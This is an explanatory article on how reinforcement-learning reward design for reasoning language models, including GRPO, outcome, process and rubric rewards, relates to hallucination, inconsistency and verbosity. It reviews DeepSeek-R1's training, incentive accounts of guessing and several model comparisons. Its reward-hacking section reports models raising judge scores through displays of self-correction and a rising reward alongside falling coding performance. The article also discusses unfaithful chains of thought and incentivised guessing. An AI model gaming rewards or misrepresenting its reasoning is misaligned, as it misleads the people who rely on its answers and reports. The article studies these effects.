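# How reward design in training shapes hallucination, inconsistency and verbosity in reasoning language models

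## How reasoning models are trained with rewards, and the three failures

A reasoning language model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought and often thousands of words long, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made these models widely known, mainly through their scores in competition mathematics and programming. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or a second model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the reward guides this whole stage of training, researchers have asked whether its design helps explain three failures of reasoning models: false statements presented as fact, reasoning that does not support the answer, and output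 much longer than the question needs.

### From pretrained model to reasoning model

Every reasoning model starts as a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a large amount of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers can then train the model to reason in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the next-token training on worked solutions, so the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and learns from their scores. In distillation, developers fine-tune the model on solutions that another, usually stronger, reasoning model has written. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is now the dominant method, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large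 Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

DeepSeek's models allow a look at the parts separately. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with no fine-tuning at all. Over 10,400 training steps the result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its chains of thought were hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1 proper the team used four stages:

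1. Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for the share of words in the target language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, of which some 600,000 were correct solutions from the stage-2 model and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general work.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning problems with general requests.

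The team tested the model after each stage, and its AIME score went from 59.0% to 74.0%, then 78.1%, then 79.8%.

Sources disagree about which model stage 3 starts from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says it continues from the stage-2 model, but Guo and colleagues report in their appendix that they went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base. By their account, the finished model's weights went through reinforcement learning only in the last stage, and any influence from the earlier round came through imitation.

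DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 samples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled models are convenient for experiments because they are free to download and cheap to run, but they were never trained with rewards themselves. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B pads its answers, the cause may be the rewards used to train its teacher, DeepSeek's choice of which solutions to keep, the fine-tuning itself, or the underlying Qwen model. Attributing an effect to reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model before and after it.

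Even before reinforcement learning, a model has usually seen reasoning traces or other models' answers. The Allen Institute for AI mixed reasoning traces and instruction data into its open Olmo 3 models before any post-training. In a matched test reported in *Olmo 3* (2025), this raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already produces at least occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that, across many samples per problem, reinforcement learning made the majority answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. DeepSeek's researchers inferred that it had made correct responses more probable without adding much fundamental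 ability. Hu and colleagues cite later work on both sides of that question. A bad habit that becomes more common during reinforcement learning may likewise have been present at a low rate beforehand.

The effects of rewards are even harder to isolate in newer pipelines. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It merged more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This step replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's previous pipeline, so rewards now affect the final model indirectly, through the specialists.

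### Where the reward comes from

The simplest rewards are computed by a rule. In mathematics, the model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the known answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, the computer runs the code against test cases. These verifiable rewards are also outcome rewards, because they depend only on the end product. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the reward as zero at every token except the last, where it equals R(x, y), a single number for the whole response y to the prompt x. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers added a format reward of equal weight for putting the chain of thought between the right tags, but neither reward depends on what the chain of thought contains.

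The prompts for DeepSeek-R1 show which tasks suit which reward.

| Task | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| General requests | 66,000 | Learned reward models |

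Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs, which consist entirely of reasoning, because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. A program can grade the remaining problems by checking the final number and ignoring the reasoning.

Tasks such as writing a poem or giving advice have no answer key, so developers train a reward model to score the responses. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to keep the reward model from favoring longer answers. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, while the safety model also evaluates the chain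 of thought.

A more recent variant replaces the single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, and a language model judges responses against it. *PaperGym* (2026) describes rubrics as easier to interpret than a single score, though a policy (the model in training) can still exploit the judge's blind spots. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and rubrics for the rest. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy is also the judge.

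Process rewards score the steps of a solution instead of its result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so ten steps at 95% each score about 0.60. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts only whether the final answer is right. They noted that its training labels wrongly count a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Using the process model to pick the best of many candidate solutions solved 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than using the outcome model. They did not use either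 model for reinforcement learning.

In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's researchers got better results from training with step scores than with outcome scores. For DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks, however, the company used no learned reward model for either outcomes or steps. A process reward model is a learned judge, which *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes sharply from a programmed check, and it inherits the errors in its labels. The DeepSeekMath team estimated that roughly 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset were wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy under direct optimisation can learn to exploit such errors.

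### From scores to training: GRPO

DeepSeek introduced the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* and later used it for R1. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response will turn out. GRPO drops that network and instead compares responses with one another.

For each question the policy writes a group of G responses. Response i earns a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

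Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation)

Training then changes the policy so as to maximise the following quantity, averaged over questions:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KLᵢₜ ]

Lᵢ is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the probability that the updated policy gives to token t with the probability that the policy gave it when generating the response. J rises as tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and as tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. The clip limits each update. With ε = 0.2, making a token with a positive advantage more than 20% likelier than before doesn't increase J further. The term KLᵢₜ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. That weight was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and only 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, where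 the team also replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the policy could drift far from its starting point. Dividing by Lᵢ affects how long responses grow, and most software libraries now average over tokens instead, as *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes.

If one of four responses in a group reaches the correct answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) notes about GRPO in general. The version that divides by G − 1 gives +1.5 and −0.5.

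If all four responses had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The rarer correct responses are, the larger the advantage each one gets. DeepSeek sampled sixteen responses per question for R1, and a single correct one among them gets an advantage of +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, since questions that the model almost always or almost never solves produce larger advantages.

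With an outcome reward, every token of a response receives the same advantage. In the group of four, the decisive line of algebra in the correct response receives +1.73, but so do a false aside about who first proved the theorem, an error that a later error cancelled, and three paragraphs of needless rechecking. In the wrong responses, the sound steps receive −0.58 along with the mistake. An "I don't know" would have scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess could only have raised the expected reward. Some of these effects cancel out over many groups. A false aside that has no bearing on the result also appears in wrong responses, and its penalties there roughly offset its gains in correct ones. The outcome reward therefore does not favour such asides on average, but it does not remove them either.

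Scoring each step makes the training signal finer, but a good step can still be penalised for errors that come after it. In the process-supervision version of GRPO, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. If a response has three steps with normalised rewards of +0.8, −1.1 and −0.4, each token in the good first step gets an advantage of −0.7.

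### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Guo and colleagues saw this with their helpfulness reward model. As training went on, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. To limit this, they used the learned reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage. Rubrics can also be exploited. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge may give credit for visible effort such as self-correction and re-verification, so a model can raise its score by displaying more of it without improving the answer. Rules are harder to exploit, but an answer that is correct by luck still passes an answer check. Not every unwanted effect of training is reward hacking, however. If a reward ignores some quality and that quality drifts, the model has not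 necessarily exploited anything.

### The three failures and how researchers measure them

**Hallucination** is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, in the answer or in the chain of thought. For example, a model asked for the birth year of an obscure chemist might reply "1871" without any sign of doubt, although nothing in its training data supports the date. On short factual questions, graders sort the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The hallucination rate then depends on the denominator. With 40 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, it is 30% of all questions, 43% of the questions the model attempted, or 50% of those it did not get right. For long answers, researchers split the text into single claims, check each against a reference, and report the share that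 is unsupported. If the model also states its confidence, they can measure calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right.

**Inconsistency** covers three different things, and a model can suffer from one without the others.

- *Between reasoning and answer.* The chain of thought works out that a train arrives at 14:40, and the final answer is 15:40. Researchers extract the conclusion of the chain and compare it with the answer, or have a judge model decide whether the one follows from the other.
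- *Between steps.* The chain assumes early on that x is positive and later substitutes x = −2. The usual measure is the share of responses with at least one invalid or contradictory step, on the verdict of human annotators or a checking model.
- *Between answers to reworded questions.* The model answers yes to "Is 91 a prime number?" and yes again to "Can you divide 91 evenly by anything besides 1 and 91?" Here the measure is how often the answers agree across rewordings. It needs a baseline, because a model that samples its words at random may also disagree with itself when the same question comes twice.

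Hu and colleagues use "unfaithful reasoning" for a related problem, a gap between the model's internal computation and the chain of thought it writes. A chain can lead logically to the answer without reflecting how the model reached it, so reading the text is not enough to detect the gap. Experimenters test for it by intervening, for example by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.

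**Verbosity** is length that makes a response no more correct or useful. For example, a model asked for 5 + 4 writes 9, counts up on a number line, checks by subtraction, and writes 9 again. A token count alone cannot identify verbosity, because a hard problem may need ten thousand tokens. Researchers therefore compare lengths at equal accuracy, count the tokens after the reasoning first reaches its final answer, or cut the reasoning short and see whether accuracy drops. Hu and colleagues use the narrower term "overthinking" for redundant reasoning that makes the model's performance worse, whereas verbosity may waste only time and money.

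## Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of naming the right year for some event. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their account of hallucination on this comparison in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining produces false statements, and that the way developers score models afterwards helps those statements persist. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

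### Why pretraining leaves errors

Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and prove that a model fitted to it will usually still produce some. They compare writing statements with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. In this yes-or-no task, half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do it by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the two tasks:

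rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the yes-or-no task) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than |E|, since every person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the model with the training text and records how much they differ in the total probability they give to the statements the model accepts. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever it is larger, simply rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones.

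A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Its δ would be close to 1, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT.

For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on the hallucination rate simplifies to roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised those birthdays, but the unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. An old estimate of Alan Turing's uses the number of facts seen once to measure how much is missing. The full theorem subtracts some small terms, which lower the 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration.

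Other errors have other causes. The bound predicts few fabricated references, because articles and books appear in many places online, yet models often fabricate them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its chain of thought and correctly counted one. A long chain of thought can fix a counting error like this, but it can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data.

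### The arithmetic of guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain on such questions, but the usual scoring gives it no reason to. Kalai and colleagues consider a grader that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Whatever the model believes, some answer has a chance of being right, so the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

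Deducting points for wrong answers changes this. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint gives 2 in one place, but its formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) The guess with a 20% chance of being right now averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points. An answer that is 75% likely to be right averages 0, and one that is 90% likely averages 0.6.

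Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as giving none for abstaining and deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the first scheme into the second. Exam boards have long used such rules. Until 2016 the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, according to the LessWrong post *Paper close reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). That corresponds to t = 0.2, so a blind guess among five options earned zero points on average.

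### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten influential benchmarks treat abstention and found that nine mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests whether a software fix works, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric assigns 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so "I don't know" may well score lower than a partly false answer. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the larger collections behind some leaderboards include questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Still, few of the headline scores that developers publish include any credit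 for abstaining.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. For the *Nature* version, the team ran the comparison again, then repeated it with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

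| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But if each wrong answer subtracted one point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56, both worse than the zero a model would get by always abstaining. Telling the models to guess reversed the accuracy ranking and almost erased the difference in errors, which suggests that GPT-5-mini had made fewer errors mainly because it abstained, not because it could answer many more questions correctly. It also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions,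 but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess.

The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that scoring caused o4-mini to guess. But a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model with nearly four times as many wrong answers.

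### Stating the penalty in the question

In 2026 Anthropic used a net score that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under this score, a model does better on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. That may be acceptable for a question about an obscure acronym, but hardly for one about an elevator's weight limit. No single penalty fits every use, and a model that isn't told the penalty cannot adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rules in the question. A good model would then abstain more as the stated penalty rises, and guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty.

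To test whether this would change what developers prefer, they tried a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives average scores per question without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a stated one-point penalty |
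|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rubric, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a team judged by accuracy would have reason to leave it out. With an open rubric, it helped in every case. The gains in the middle column come from a different procedure, though, because the instructions there say to guess. Instead of abstaining, the model used its two answers to choose the better one. Under the one-point penalty, the safeguard improved scores even when the prompt did not mention the penalty, raising GPT-5's score, for example, from 0.05 to 0.28. Most of the benefit therefore comes from penalising errors at all. Stating the penalty also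 makes it possible to test whether a model can adjust, and the four models did only moderately well. They nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary closed questions are more realistic than questions that include one. They also classify responses only as correct, wrong or abstaining, which leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1871".

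### From test scores to training rewards

All of this evidence concerns tests, which do not themselves change a model's weights. OpenAI states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues describe an indirect route, in which developers use scores to choose data, algorithms and the model to release, and over many choices favour models that guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala (2025) went further and said that post-training itself penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. The paper did not examine any company's training rewards, and it cites several post-training methods that reduced hallucination.

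For verifiable rewards, however, the step from test to training is short, because the reward is the same right-or-wrong mark. Suppose the policy writes sixteen responses to a question, and ten are guesses, of which two are correct, while six are abstentions. The rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. Under GRPO each correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong guess and each abstention −0.38. Averaged over the ten guesses, the advantage of guessing is +0.23, so the update favours guessing over abstaining. If a wrong answer cost 3 points, the same sixteen responses would give guesses an average of −0.50 and abstentions +0.83. (Researchers have since trained models with rewards of this kind.)

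The calculation also shows when the pressure to guess is weak. If the policy never abstains, training has no abstentions to discourage and simply doesn't introduce any. If none of the sixteen guesses is right, every advantage is zero. With random birthdays, a group of sixteen guesses contains a correct one only about 4% of the time, so questions the model can only answer by guessing at random rarely produce an update, though the update is large when they do. Much of the pressure would therefore have to come from questions the model sometimes gets right. Most verifiable rewards also come from mathematics and code, where a worked attempt is usually better than giving up. A habit learned there must carry over to questions about people and dates before it produces the usual kind of hallucination, and the calculation doesn't show how far it does.

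Learned reward models may score abstentions and errors differently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to these models, reasoning that if a reward model scores detail and confidence above accuracy, the policy will move towards detailed fabrications. The effect depends on what the reward model has learned, and one that gives false claims lower scores would push the policy away from fabrication.

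### Li and Ng's three theorems

Kalai and colleagues do not address how training changes one policy into the next. Li and Ng (2025) take up that question in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which also compares existing models and proposes a new training method. They consider the same right-or-wrong reward and offer three theorems to explain why training on it induces hallucinations, but none of the theorems explains this convincingly.

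**Gradient variance.** Training cannot compute the ideal update exactly, so it estimates it from sampled responses. In the simplest estimator, a response y to the prompt x contributes

g = R(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

where R(y) is the reward and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely under the policy π. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, then g is zero with probability 1 − p. Li and Ng find that the variance of g is on the order of p(1 − p) times the squared length of that direction, and conclude that it is extremely high when p is small.

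The formula gives the opposite result. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09 to about 0.01. The variance relative to the squared mean, (1 − p)/p, does grow, from 1 to 9 to 99. Li and Ng refer to variance relative to the mean at one point in their proof, and in that form the result is correct and useful. On hard questions, most samples teach the model nothing, and the occasional success dominates the update. This noise makes learning slow and erratic, but it doesn't favour false statements over true ones or over abstentions. GRPO also uses a different estimator, with the advantage in place of the raw reward.

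**Forced entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. Li and Ng argue that when correct answers are rare, the policy must keep its entropy above some minimum to find them, and that this randomness increases the risk of hallucination. Their proof starts by requiring every unexplored response to keep a probability of at least ε. This is a condition for successful exploration, but the reward does not enforce it. A policy that always answers correctly maximizes expected reward, and its entropy can be zero. The condition also cannot hold for many responses at once. If ε is 0.001, for example, at most a thousand responses can meet it.

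In practice, entropy often drops sharply during this kind of training, and engineers add measures to keep it up. A policy that has settled early on a few responses may well hallucinate, but the cause would be low entropy rather than the high entropy in the theorem.

If a policy always gives the same wrong answer, its reward is always zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and training cannot correct it. This helps explain why reinforcement learning may leave a confident error in place. Li and Ng call such a policy a spurious local optimum, although they note in their proof that it sits at a minimum of the quantity that training tries to maximise. It is more accurately called a stationary point, a point where the updates stop.

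A policy that always says "I don't know" is also a stationary point, because its reward is always zero and so its gradient is zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model to end up giving false answers rather than abstaining. The guessing argument does, once the policy sometimes abstains and sometimes guesses right.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In their view, a transformer cannot abstain because it must always produce a next token, and its probabilities reflect how often words occur together rather than knowledge. Incentives could then change the style of its output but not its tendency to hallucinate. Their evidence is their own "Licensing Oracle",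 an external program that checks claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

A transformer has to produce tokens, but it can produce "I don't know" as its output. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to say this, but maintain that it has no internal basis for deciding when to. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are hard to reconcile with that, since it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The oracle experiments show that an outside check can be enough to stop false answers, but not that it is the only way to reduce them. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a system that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a system would be of limited use, and they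 do not claim that changing incentives would eliminate hallucination in a general-purpose model. The two sides agree more than the rebuttal's title suggests, as both trace the original errors to a model that has learned to continue text plausibly where its data are thin.

According to the LessWrong post, leading models have come to hallucinate less while their benchmark scores kept rising, which would be surprising if developers train for benchmarks that reward guessing. Its author gave the preprint's opening question, about Kalai's birthday, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and both answered that they did not know. DeepSeek's chat model invented a date three times in a row, but it too gave that answer once the prompt offered the option. The *Nature* version also says that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. The incentive account fits this decline only if the reward for guessing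 is one pressure among several. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers evidently sometimes accept a lower score in return for fewer errors.

*Paper close reading* also asks why developers could not train a model to guess only on tests. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when an added instruction told it to guess, which suggests that this is at least partly possible. If a model could reliably recognise a test, benchmarks would do little harm to its behaviour elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues hold that models currently have no way to tell and stay "in exam mode". They assume that the guessing habit generalises this way and do not test it in training.

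Another objection in the post is that graders make mistakes. The formal argument depends on the grader knowing the right answer, but people and reward models can accept a plausible falsehood. If a grader passes half of all wrong answers, a penalty meant to make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence makes it worthwhile above 50%. Kalai and colleagues mention that language-model judges sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones. This does not contradict their account, but it limits the remedy, because a penalty deters only the errors that the grader catches.

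The most direct attempt to test the idea, Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), gave a mixed result. Naboulsi registered his predictions, then put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure but real ones, and some had none. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. When the prompt asked for citations, fabrication rose sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of the citations, without labels for which were real. It ranked the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

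Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, which would have suggested that incentives were responsible rather than a general change in behaviour. The results did not show this pattern, even after he added three more models to increase the test's statistical power. He notes that instruction-following alone could explain the other results, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations on request whether or not it has any. He concludes that proving the reward causes fabrication would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

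## Evidence on whether reinforcement learning increases hallucination

Most studies of whether reinforcement learning increases hallucination compare a released reasoning model with a similar released model that does not reason. The two usually differ in training data and fine-tuning as well as in rewards. A few research groups have instead trained models themselves and tested them before and after reinforcement learning.

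Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources for evidence that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy. They looked for a single, specified change that clearly raised reasoning ability and clearly lowered factual reliability while the starting model, test questions and graders stayed the same. None of the sources established such an effect, but Yu and colleagues stress that this leaves the question open. Their criterion is stricter than necessary for studying rewards, because a reward could increase hallucination without improving reasoning.

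### Pairs of released models

Li and Ng compared twelve models in six groups and found much higher hallucination rates among the reasoning models on three tests. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a model answers questions in its own words and a second model judges whether the answers are true. In HaluEval, a model is given a question and two candidate answers and must choose the correct one. A wrong choice counts as a hallucination, even though the model did not make up the answer.

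Li and Ng suspect that the outcome reward increases hallucination, and they propose a training method, FSPO, that adds a reward for factual steps. But only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, went through reinforcement learning. The other four are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions, so comparisons involving them show an effect of distillation. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model with different post-training.

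Li and Ng read 200 responses to HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's mistakes to incorrect reasoning steps. The sample left out questions that V3 got wrong and R1 got right, so it can't show whether the reasoning did more harm than good.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve pairs of reasoning and comparison models by how developers trained the reasoning model. It measures their accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of factual questions. The table covers the seven pairs that involve reinforcement learning and gives the comparison model's accuracy first and the reasoning model's second.

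| Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, thinking off | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| *Reinforcement learning only* | | | |
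| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |

In the other five pairs, the reasoning model was trained only by fine-tuning, usually on a stronger model's solutions. Average accuracy over the two tests fell in all five, by 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points. Yao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination, and that either stage alone tends to increase it.

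The pairs don't support such a simple rule. Qwen3-32B has the same weights in both conditions, so its gain reflects thinking at inference time rather than a difference in training. GLM-4-Z1-9B started from a model that its developers never released, not from GLM-4-9B. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on factual questions as well as reasoning problems, which could explain its gain even if the rewards contributed nothing. The three pairs with reinforcement learning alone are the closest to a before-and-after comparison, and accuracy fell in five of their six results. But different teams trained those models on different data, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need much stricter control.

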